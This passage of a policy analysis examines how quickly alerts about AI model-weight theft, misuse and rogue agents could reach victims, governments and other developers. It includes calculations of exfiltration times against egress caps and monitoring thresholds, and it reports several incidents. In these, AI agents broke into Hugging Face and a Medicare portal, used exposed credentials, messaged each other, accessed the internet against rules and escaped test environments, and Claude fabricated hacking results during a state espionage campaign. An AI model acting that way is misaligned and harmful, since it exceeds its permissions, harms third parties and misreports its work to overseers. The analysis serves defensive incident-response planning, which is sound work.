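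Military contacts between the US and China were improving in late 2026. Officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on safety at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The Shanghai meeting went ahead even though the US had tightened its restrictions on AI chips on 16 November. This is a modest sign that these contacts can survive a trade dispute, though a chip rule is a much milder test than a US politician's visit to Taiwan or a Chinese balloon over the US.

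After the September summit, the US and Chinese governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November they were still negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, and the Korea Times attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement within the American administration. On 30 November, the US government warned American companies about growing risks in China, and the Chinese government accused it of smearing China. Trump and Xi still expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

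### Why a warning persuades more than a denial

A call on such a line has to be believable as well as quick. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a power company's network and think the intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. They ask the US government, which denies an attack, as it probably would whether or not it was guilty. If a guilty government denies 95% of the time and an innocent one 98%, the denial lowers the probability of an attack only from 50% to about 49%.

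Now suppose the American government calls first, before anyone in China has noticed anything. An attacker would rarely give away its own operation, so say that a guilty government calls first 2% of the time and an innocent one 60%. These figures are invented too. After the call, the probability of an attack is

P(attack | warning) = (0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.03

The warning has almost completely cleared the American government of suspicion. A later denial can still help if it comes with evidence that Chinese engineers can compare with their own logs, such as the agent's instructions and the time its developer shut it down.

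But once governments expect warnings, silence looks suspicious. With the same figures, the probability of an attack rises to 71% if no warning comes. An innocent government may be silent because the company hasn't told anyone or, as in the Australian case, hasn't noticed the incident.

### What the governments would have to pass on

Lizzi Lee, a specialist in the Chinese economy, and Simon Hedlin, an AI policy researcher, make a similar objection to the whole plan in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. They argue that American and Chinese AI companies don't currently give their governments the information the channel would need.

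They note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that bills to change this have stalled. The government also has little capacity to find out for itself. Its main AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for the British equivalent, even though American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers released one.

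China's government has more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin find that it has spread that power across several bodies, including the internet regulator and the ministries for industry and for science. Some of these bodies lack technical skills. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or its internal records. A Chinese official who receives a warning may therefore lack either the expertise to judge it or the authority to act on it.

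Lee and Hedlin want the US to require testing of frontier models and build an enforceable incident-response system. They suggest that China's internet regulator decide what companies must report, while technical agencies check the companies' evaluations. Reporting rules will reveal little about the misuse of open-weight models, because developers can't monitor how those models are used very well.

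Their objection matters because a line between two governments that know very little would hardly change what either believes. In the example above, if American companies report so few incidents that an innocent government can call first only 5% of the time, a warning lowers the probability of an attack to 29% instead of 3%, and silence leaves it at about 51%.

The argument is stronger for some incidents than for others. China already requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, so its government might hear of a break-in at an AI company quickly. It is less likely to learn that a model has behaved dangerously in a test. The American government is less well placed to learn of either.

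Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) take the other view in *Before the first AI crisis*, arguing that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. There is a good practical case for this, because the preparation takes months and can't be done during an emergency. The two sides can exchange names and cryptographic keys, agree on translations of technical terms and run drills without any company reports.

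A government can also ask a question before its companies tell it anything. If Australian officials had noticed the agent in their Medicare portal in June and asked about one network address, OpenAI could have searched its records for that address without waiting for its own review. Chinese officials could ask about an American agent in the same way, if American officials know whom to call at the company and the company answers.

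It therefore makes sense to open the line for questions now, with a 24-hour limit on a first reply like the one in the health regulations. The line would also become useful for warnings once companies had to report incidents. The danger is that both governments will stop after opening the line, because announcing a hotline is much easier than passing a reporting law.

Neither step would make the channel suitable for most weight thefts. If a Chinese group were the main suspect, the Chinese government would learn from an American call that investigators had noticed the theft. Even if the thief were an ordinary criminal, it would learn that a stolen copy of a frontier model was on a server somewhere, and Chinese intelligence might find it first. American officials would probably not call, and Chinese officials would probably not either if a Chinese model were stolen. For theft, a developer will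 have to rely on its direct contacts with hosting companies and on governments it trusts not to want the model for themselves.

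## Whether an alert can arrive in time after weight theft

Calling a hosting company directly helps only while the stolen copy is still on that company's machines. Whether the copy is still there depends on how fast the weights left and how long the developer took to notice. In the time test, the first deadline after a theft passes when the thief has a complete copy.

### How long the copying takes

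Consider an illustrative model with one trillion parameters that take up one byte each. Its file is 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. Copying S bytes over a connection that carries r bits per second takes

t(copy) = 8S / r

A fast data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) therefore moves the model in about 13 minutes. The table gives the times for slower links and for a company that lets only 100 gigabytes (GB) a day leave the systems that store its weights.

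| Speed of outgoing traffic | Time for a full copy | Share copied after six hours | Latest time for an outside warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | All | 72 minutes before the copying starts |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | All | 48 minutes after it starts |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 27% | 21 hours after it starts |
| Cap of 100 GB a day | 10 days | 2.5% | 9.9 days after it starts |

The third column uses the six hours that the engineer in the Sunday case took to notice the transfer. The last column assumes that another developer finds an intruder in its own network and sends out the intruder's network address. The company losing its weights reads the message within 15 minutes, searches its logs for an hour and needs ten minutes to cut the connection. Those 85 minutes have to fit into the remaining copying time.

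The Sunday transfer averaged about 430 Mbit/s. At that speed, copying a 1 TB model takes 5.1 hours, so the thief would have had all of it by about 2:10 a.m., 50 minutes before the engineer noticed anything.

An alert from the victim to other companies rarely helps stop the copying, because a developer that knows about the transfer can usually cut the connection itself. A warning to the victim can help, but at ordinary network speeds it has to come within minutes or hours. A warning sent 24 hours after copying begins is too late in every row except the last, and Apollo Research's proposal would give companies 24 hours just to notify the government. Stopping a transfer partway is still worthwhile, because a model generally needs all its layers to work, so a thief with 27% of the file has little of use.

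### How long it takes to notice an intruder

Intruders often stay in a network for days or months before anyone detects them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025. The median time between break-in and detection was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases, the median was 122 days.

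If a thief started copying on the day of the break-in, he would finish four days before the median detection even under a cap of 100 GB a day. The company would need a cap of about 71 GB a day to stretch the copying over 14 days, or about 8 GB a day to stretch it over 122 days.

This comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because the 14 days count from the break-in, and an intruder may spend most of them looking for something worth taking. A terabyte leaving a weight server is also easier to notice than somebody quietly reading files. But the comparison is too optimistic in another respect, because Mandiant can count only the intrusions that somebody found. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, argued that most attacks by states go undetected. Ladish based this on leaked records of the US National Security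 Agency, most of whose targets never appear in public disclosures. That shows only that the attacks were not made public. Some victims may have noticed and kept quiet, which would leave the next target equally unwarned.

Outside organisations already detect many intrusions. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), victims found the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, an outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attacker told them in the other 14%. Attackers who announce themselves usually want a ransom. A thief who plans to use a stolen model quietly has no reason to announce the theft, so tips from outside are more important.

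Anthropic received such a tip in April 2026. Contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The access path had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it, so nearly all the delay came before the warning. Nobody took any weights, and revoking a key is simpler than removing a skilled intruder, but the case suggests that the 85 minutes in the table are realistic for a company that takes a warning seriously.

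Defenders also have less time to respond to small intrusions than they used to. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to a second group that does the serious damage. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A developer's security desk therefore can't wait until after the weekend to investigate a routine malware warning from an employee's laptop.

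### Limiting what can leave

Model weights are so large that a low cap on outgoing traffic slows their theft, which gives defenders more time and makes the transfer easier to notice. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes preliminary limits, introduced in May 2025, on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the company's weights. The limits are among more than 100 controls under the third of its AI safety levels. Security systems can also block traffic that looks unusual.

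Suppose the monitoring raises an alarm once 50 GB, or 5% of the illustrative model, has left without explanation. Under the cap of 100 GB a day, this takes 12 hours, which leaves staff nine and a half days to investigate before the copy is complete. At 10 Gbit/s, the alarm comes after 40 seconds and the copy is complete less than 13 minutes later, so only an automatic block would be fast enough.

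Limits on outgoing data are harder to apply to the machines that answer customers, which also hold the weights. A developer whose models write a trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, at about four bytes each, sends out 4 TB of answers daily. A company-wide limit of 100 GB a day would block almost all of them. But if 1,000 groups of machines share the work equally, each sends only 4 GB a day, so the developer can set a low limit for each group and monitor the total as well.

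In its full report on the 2025 measures, Anthropic called the limits experimental. It expected to lower them over time, until copying the weights unnoticed would be very difficult even for an attacker who had compromised much of its network. The report did not give the limits, although the protection depends on how low they are. A cap of 1 TB a day would delay the theft of the illustrative model by one day, while a cap of 10 GB a day would delay it by 100 days. Anthropic has good reason to keep the figure from thieves, but an outside auditor could check it without publishing it.

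Anthropic still listed the traffic limits among ten controls in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. The company blacked out its caveats on six of the ten and didn't identify which six, so the public can't tell whether the limits have important exceptions.

OpenAI has disclosed less about outgoing traffic. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training after the Hugging Face breach to harden its training systems, through measures including isolation and network controls. The report doesn't mention a cap on the volume of outgoing data. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that work on Astra and other models with strong hacking abilities now has restricted network access and stronger protection of weights.

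Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* also mentions encrypted checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model. A thief who takes an encrypted file without its key can't run the model. A theft alert should therefore state whether the files were encrypted and whether the thief could have reached the key, because a theft of encrypted files alone may need only an ordinary investigation, not an emergency response.

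Cutting the network connection would be safer than limiting it. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October, it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models for users in isolated environments soon. The prototypes mainly tested how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and Anthropic gave less attention to the physical security these environments would also need. This is progress since May, but most of the protection is not yet in place.

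### How strong the protection is

According to rud.is, Anthropic's current security measures are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and state hackers who exploit unknown software flaws are out of scope, and Anthropic believes no frontier developer could stop them. Anthropic has an interest in describing its competitors as no better than itself, but others agree. *Closing the AI Security Gap* and the Financial Times both place frontier companies at roughly level 3 on the RAND scale.

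In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most developers were between levels 2 and 3, so the industry has moved up by perhaps half a level in more than two years. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic names level 4 in the industry recommendations of its February 2026 policy. Ladish said that level 4 can be enough against a state that puts only moderate resources into an attack, for example because the target is number 400 on its list. The developer of a leading AI model will probably be much higher on the list.

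Anthropic also expects protecting weights to get harder, rud.is reports. New data centres add places to attack, and some are less secure than others. Attackers' abilities may grow faster than defences as models improve. And when companies block other ways of obtaining a model's abilities, such as adversarial distillation, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. If that is right, the companies' successful cooperation against copycat models increases their need for a good channel for theft alerts.

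### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

There is no well-known, confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights from 2025 or 2026. A news search for one turns up the Hugging Face breach. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports the company's warning that intruders had exposed internal datasets and user credentials, but doesn't mention stolen model weights.

The lack of a confirmed case of weight theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because a quick search can miss a case and can't find a theft that nobody has noticed. If espionage intrusions still go unnoticed for a median of 122 days, about half of those that began in early August 2026 were still undiscovered in early December. The lack of a confirmed case also means that nobody has publicly tested an alert channel on the event for which companies most need one.

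The nearest precedent at a leading developer is an intrusion at OpenAI. Early in 2023, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. Managers told staff and the board in April 2023, but they didn't tell the public or the FBI because they believed the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024, about 15 months after staff learned of it.

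OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but it judged the danger mainly by what he had taken from OpenAI. He might have tried the same approach on other developers. Sending them his network addresses and a description of how he got in would have let them check within hours, without revealing anything about OpenAI's technology. It isn't publicly known whether any of them received a private warning.

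### What an alert can still do after the copy

Once a thief has all the weights, other organisations can still make the model harder to spread, run or use. How much they can do depends on who the thief is.

| Who acts | A state with its own chips | A criminal group | Someone who publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other developers look for the same intruder | Useful, because the state probably wants their models too | Useful if the group attacks several companies | Little use if the source is an employee |
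| Hosts remove uploaded copies | No use if the state keeps its copy private | Some use against open sales | Slows the spread |
| Cloud companies look for the running model | No use | Most useful here, because the group probably has to rent chips | Some use against people who rent chips to run it |
| Agencies trace and deter | Can expose and punish the theft, but not recover the copy | Can make arrests and seize servers | Can find the source, but not recall the file |
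| Defenders prepare for attacks | The main option left | Useful | Useful, but with little time |

An alert to other developers quickly becomes outdated if it contains only network addresses. Kutscher notes that attackers often change their infrastructure and recommends also looking for unusual behaviour, such as bulk transfers or odd use of access tokens. The sender should therefore describe what the intruder did as well as where the traffic came from. The sender should also name any supplier through which the intruder arrived, because frontier developers share many suppliers, and Mandiant's investigators have seen attackers steal keys from a software supplier and use them to enter its customers' systems.

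The recipients also need records that go back far enough. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, but at least half of the espionage intrusions in Mandiant's figures lasted 122 days or longer, and cases involving one particular hidden backdoor averaged 393 days. A developer that receives an alert in December may already have deleted the evidence of a break-in in August. The sender of an alert should therefore ask recipients to save their logs first, before searching them.

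An intruder who could read a model's weights may also have been able to change them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn that attackers may tamper with a model to plant hidden behaviour, and they consider defences against this even less developed than those against theft. After a theft, the developer should check its remaining copy against a trusted record before assuring customers that the model is safe to use.

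A hosting company can compare uploaded files with the fingerprints in an alert and remove exact matches within minutes. Altered files need a looser comparison, such as one based on the number and shape of the model's layers or a sample of its weights. The developer would have to build a tool for this in advance and trust the host with it, and the tool still couldn't match an encrypted copy.

The spread of Meta's LLaMA shows how little removal does once many people want a file. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a link to them on 4chan, a message board. People downloaded the files from one another, so no single host could stop the sharing. Meta sent removal requests to sites that carried copies or download tools, but the weights stayed available. The case differs from theft because the weights leaked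 from a wide group of recipients, and Meta released the next version for almost anyone to download that July. Even so, a stolen model would be just as hard to remove once it had spread this way.

LLaMA was also small. Its four versions had about 117 billion parameters in total, or 235 GB at two bytes per parameter. If everyone who has the files passes on one full copy at 100 Mbit/s, the number of copies doubles every 5.2 hours, so one copy becomes about 24 after a day and nearly 600 after two. Under the same assumption, copies of a 1 TB model double every 22 hours, which gives only four or five after two days. Faster connections would shorten both times, but hosts would still have longer to act when the model is larger. They can use that time over a weekend only if their contact points answer then.

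Running the illustrative model takes at least 13 chips with 80 GB of memory each just to hold the weights, and many more to serve a lot of users. Few people own such equipment, so a criminal group would probably have to rent it from a cloud company, as would most people who downloaded a published copy. Hardware requirements protected LLaMA much less, because hobbyists had its smaller versions running on laptops within weeks.

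A cloud company can search for new customers who rented enough chips soon after the theft and brought in a file of about the right size. Many honest customers will fit that description, so the company needs to check the matches against payment records and network addresses before shutting down any accounts. The company usually can't look inside a customer's machine, and confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to keep weights secret while a model runs, may make this harder. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth among their priorities for AI security, but a thief who rents the same hardware can use it to hide a stolen model from the cloud company.

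If the thief sells access to the model, the developer can buy access and compare the answers with those from its own model. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. The company made it to protect the integrity of its own service, so using it to recognise a stolen model elsewhere would take further work, especially if the thief had retrained the model. A match would still convince a cloud company more than a similar file size would, and could justify a freeze.

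Government investigators can work for months after a theft if someone has saved the evidence. Good access controls shorten the list of suspects. Anthropic reported in 2025 that any employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the permission expires automatically. If an employee published the weights, records of these approvals would show who had recently had access. They would help less against an intruder who had bypassed the controls.

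When a state is behind the theft, an agency can expose the operation, impose sanctions or charge people it may never arrest. None of this gets the copy back, but it may make the next theft less attractive. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the most important priority, and sharing information and incidents as the second. Deterrence depends on sharing, because a government can't punish a theft that the victim has kept secret.

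The people who run hospitals, banks and power grids can prepare for what the stolen model can do, and this works even if nobody finds the thief. Governments have limited the damage from stolen secrets in this way before. Ladish describes how Chinese state hackers took 22 million US personnel records, which could help them identify CIA officers posing as diplomats. The United States couldn't get the records back, so it withdrew officers from their posts.

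A thief can use a stolen model sooner than most stolen secrets. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose plans China stole and used to build a similar aircraft. Building an aircraft from plans takes years of engineering, but a thief with suitable chips can run a model as soon as it is installed. Removing the model's safeguards need not take long either. Ladish's research group stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

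After a theft, the developer still has the original model, and defenders can use it. OpenAI reports that Astra discovered two previously unknown software flaws during testing, which the company is disclosing to the software's maintainers. If somebody stole such a model, its developer could give software makers and infrastructure operators priority access, so they could find and fix the same flaws before the thief used them. They would need a head start, since attackers now begin exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before a fix exists, by Kutscher's estimate. The developer would also have to accept a greater risk that people given access would misuse the model.

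A national cyber agency could also tell hospitals that it expects more attacks on a certain kind of remote-access system and ask them to install updates this week. The message would still be useful if it leaked, and it would reveal little to the thief.

This kind of warning can help long after the weights are copied. If a state copies them two weeks after breaking in and the victim notices 122 days after the break-in, the state has had the model for 108 days. A freeze is useless by then, but defenders can still repair flaws that the state could otherwise exploit. Biological threats leave less time because, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out, threat detection and countermeasures take longer to scale up than they do for cyberattacks. If the stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer should tell health and security agencies as soon as it confirms the theft,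 without waiting to identify the thief.

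## Whether an alert can arrive in time against misuse and unauthorised agents

When somebody misuses a model that runs on its developer's own machines, the developer can close the account without having to track down a stolen copy. But the developer first has to find the misuse among millions of legitimate requests, and closing the account doesn't help the people the user has already attacked.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude

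In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work.

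Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company worked out how far the campaign reached and closed accounts as it identified them. It told affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and notified the authorities and industry partners. Anthropic published its account on 13 November, about two months after the detection. The report doesn't include the campaign's start date, so t(detect) is unknown. The dates of the individual notices are also missing, so a victim may have heard anywhere from the first day to the tenth.

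That difference matters because the attacks were fast. In the report's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness in a target's systems, and another two to six hours to pull useful information out of a database. The human operators spent at most half an hour on approvals. Even allowing for the steps in between, an organisation that GTG-1002 attacked on the first day of the investigation could have lost its data more than a week before the investigation ended, so Anthropic was right to send notices as it went along.

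Anthropic had a reason to check before notifying the targets, though. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting that it had obtained passwords that didn't work. Anthropic's records therefore contained reports of break-ins that had never happened, and a same-day notice based on them would have told some organisations that they had lost data when they hadn't. A heads-up can deal with this by stating what is uncertain. It can say that an attacker used the sender's model against the recipient's network, that the model reported getting in, that this may be false, and what to look for. If each of the 30 targets spent a day searching its logs, the total would be 30 days of work, which most security managers would accept to find a handful of real intrusions by a foreign intelligence service.

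### What a same-day alert to rivals could have changed

Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. If it had alerted other developers on the day it detected the group, they could have searched their own records for the same network addresses, sign-up patterns and story about testing defences. A match in old records might have revealed victims Anthropic had no way of knowing about. This benefit doesn't depend on what the group did next, and it is the best argument for the alert.

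An alert might also stop the group from continuing elsewhere. Because their accounts were closed over ten days, the operators learned early on that somebody had noticed them. They had built their system mostly from ordinary open-source tools and used Claude to carry out the tasks, so they could probably have connected another company's model without starting again.

An alert stops a banned user only if they move to a developer that received it and that developer recognises them from it. Suppose half of banned users move to such a developer. A state group can buy new addresses and accounts, so the developer might recognise it only 20% of the time, which gives the alert a 10% chance of stopping the group. An amateur who reuses the same e-mail address and payment card might be recognised 80% of the time, which raises the chance to 40%. These figures are guesses, but alerts between developers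 will generally stop careless users more often than state groups.

Open-weight models lower a, because their developers can't see who uses them. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it expects open models to match the abilities of its own hacking agents soon. If that is right, telling other developers about a banned user will become less valuable over time, but telling the targets will remain as valuable, since they have to repair their systems whichever model the attacker uses.

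Anthropic notified some industry partners, but it hasn't named them or said what they received. Its public report, published in November, contains no network addresses or account details that a security team could search for. The report explains the method well, but a developer that first heard of the campaign from it would have been two months behind. Anthropic publishes such reports from time to time, including in August 2025 and September 2026. They are a form of information sharing, and a company shouldn't count them as alerts.

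### The agent incidents of 2026

The dates are better documented for cases in which AI agents acted without permission, because governments and victims, as well as the developers, have published accounts. The table gives the main dates, with GTG-1002 for comparison.

| Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to the victim | Notice to government | Notice to peers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
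| GTG-1002 uses Claude for espionage, start unknown | Mid-September 2025 | During the ten-day investigation | Exact date unknown | Some industry partners, date unknown | 13 November 2025 |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July 2026 | Alarm on 19 July, link to the attack on 20 July | 20 July, after Hugging Face had found the attack itself | Hugging Face told the police by 16 July; OpenAI's notice unknown | Unknown | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
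| An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | By 12 August | E-mail on 10 September, read on 11 September | The portal's owner told the cyber agency on 15 September | Unknown | 23 September, by the prime minister |
| An Anthropic model sends the Philadelphia police a false tip, July | Late September | Early October | The victim was a public body | Unknown | October |
| An Anthropic model submits 20 incomplete visa applications, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The victim was the State Department | Unknown | October |
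| Anthropic and Meta models reach beyond their test environments, in separate incidents | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 2026 |

The column for peers has the fewest entries. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly demanding more details about the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that at least some of them had received none privately.

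### Eight days to notice the Hugging Face attack

According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, its agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems at 4:38 a.m. UTC on Saturday 11 July and were copying source code early on Monday. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without outside help. Its reconstruction of the attackers' actions, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, ends at 2:14 p.m. on Monday.

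At 12:03 p.m. on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm that led to the discovery. More than eight days had passed since the first secrets leaked, and the attack had been over for nearly six. Staff began stopping the tests within six hours. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel login credentials they had found among the agents' files, though they didn't yet know where the credentials had been used. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced some of them after a break-in on its own systems, which is how OpenAI learned that the attacker was its own software (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

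In the time test, t(detect) was just over eight days, while t(decide) and t(reach) together took at most 36 hours. The notice came too late to limit the attack, but it was still useful, because Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company had reported the intrusion to the police four days before the notice without knowing whose model was behind it.

OpenAI had several chances to act before the July attack. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training experiment used exposed credentials to set up an application on Hugging Face's platform. Around that time, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents leaving each other messages and accessing the internet against the rules. If the team had traced that access, it could have warned Hugging Face about the exposed credentials more than six weeks before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents in a hacking test,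 but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal system, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They repaired the system, told the software's maker about the flaw the next day, and let the tests resume on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

According to OpenAI, the people leading the July response didn't know what the other team had seen in May. So the first alert that failed was between two teams in the same company. Counting from 27 June, when a person first looked at the evidence and decided it wasn't serious, the longest delay was in the decision rather than the detection. But an outside alert that day would have had no obvious recipient, because the agents had not yet attacked anybody in the way they later did, so the staff needed a rule for stopping the test instead.

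This account of the early signs relies on OpenAI's own admissions. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only between 7 and 13 July. The admissions are embarrassing for OpenAI, which makes them easier to believe, but no outsider has checked whether they are complete.

At 9:41 am on 10 July, the agents found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users. They extracted the first secrets from the company's systems 19 hours later, started running commands there after 30 hours, and were copying source code after 63. OpenAI now aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor picking up worrying behaviour, and to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. If a monitor had flagged the agents at 9:41 and Hugging Face had received a call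 an hour later, answered it within 15 minutes and spent an hour checking, it could have cancelled the credentials by noon, more than 16 hours before the agents extracted the first secrets.

This would more likely have delayed the attack than prevented it, because the agents might have found other credentials. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, it improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight, so the next incident will be a fairer test. The new targets also apply only within the company. Under OpenAI's plan, someone will have the authority to coordinate notices to affected outsiders, but the plan sets no specific deadline for sending them.

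### Eighty-four days in Australia

ACS Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives much more exact dates for the Medicare case, based on almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. An OpenAI agent got into the portal before dawn on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days later. The company sent its e-mail 29 days after that, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September.

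Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked the mailbox once a day. It saw the message at 2:12 p.m. on 11 September, after 35.5 hours. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, its security staff began checking whether the flaw was real on Monday 14 September, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, the next day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the e-mail. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency did not ask it for details until 22 September.

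Detection therefore took longest, about two-thirds of the time before the e-mail, and deciding to tell the agencies took nearly all the rest. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI waited because it hoped to finish its investigation and send the agencies a full account, and that it now accepts it should have shared its early findings. For those four weeks, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the server's owner didn't know about, and someone with worse intentions could have used it. No patient records were involved, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) and OpenAI's own review.

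The alert was delivered clumsily. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, conceded that the mailbox could be managed better and said that it was prone to receiving hoaxes. But a perfect contact point would have saved only a day and a half out of 84 days, plus some of the time the agency needed to believe the message. Australia's cyber agency already runs a 24-hour telephone hotline, and OpenAI could have called it on 12 August with a three-sentence report.

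Six days after the e-mail, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying publication makes sense while a victim still has a vulnerability to fix, but it doesn't justify delaying notice to the victim. The framework would be better if it set a separate, much shorter deadline for that notice.

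The Philadelphia police case follows the same pattern. Detection took between seven and 13 weeks, and the notice followed about two weeks later. For the visa applications, the dates that would show how long each stage took are missing.

### When the victim asks first

Contact points and directories mainly shorten the time it takes to deliver an alert, which was never the longest stage in these cases. But victims can also send alerts to the developer, and these shorten the time to detection.

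Hugging Face had found the intrusion by 13 July, six days before OpenAI's alarm. When the two companies compared notes on 20 July, they learned that an internet name belonging to one of OpenAI's internal systems had already appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. If Hugging Face's investigators had found the name by then and told OpenAI, somebody there could have recognised it the same day.

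That would not have helped Hugging Face, because the attackers had already left, but it would have helped OpenAI, where the agents carried on and took over a research cluster on 19 July. It might also have helped the other services that the agents had touched. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) published an update that counted four accounts on four services in connection with the attack and said it was notifying the owners directly.

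A developer can make such questions easy by keeping a desk, open at all hours, whose only job is to tell victims whether the activity they have seen came from its systems. The victim gives a time, a network address or a name from its logs, and the desk searches the developer's records of outgoing traffic. Hugging Face could have sent the same question to ten developers on 14 July. Nine would have found nothing, after searching for perhaps an hour each.

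This approach has limits. A victim who asks ten companies also reveals the break-in to all ten. A developer has no records of an agent that someone else runs on an open-weight model. Agents also tend to work through other people's machines. Most of the activity that reached Hugging Face came from a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and Hugging Face could trace the attack further only because it recovered some of the agents' logs from there. In Australia, nobody could have asked because the government had not noticed the intrusion, and its investigators are now examining why.

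### A contractor that several developers share

Developers sometimes hire the same outside company to test their models. For example, the security company Irregular has run tests for both OpenAI and Anthropic. If such a company sets up a test incorrectly, one client's agents could escape the test environment this month and another client's next month. Warning all clients after the first escape could prevent the second.

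Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI has said incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from the attack on Hugging Face. That makes it less likely that a warning about one would have stopped the other. Tests at the same contractor could still have shared a weakness, since separate incidents can have the same cause.

Events inside OpenAI offer some evidence that a warning would help. The same kind of behaviour appeared in May, June and July, in tests using the same internal software, and different people dealt with it each time. If each group had known what the previous one had seen, they would have been more likely to keep the tests switched off after 5 July. A contractor's clients are in a similar position, although what separates them is confidentiality agreements.

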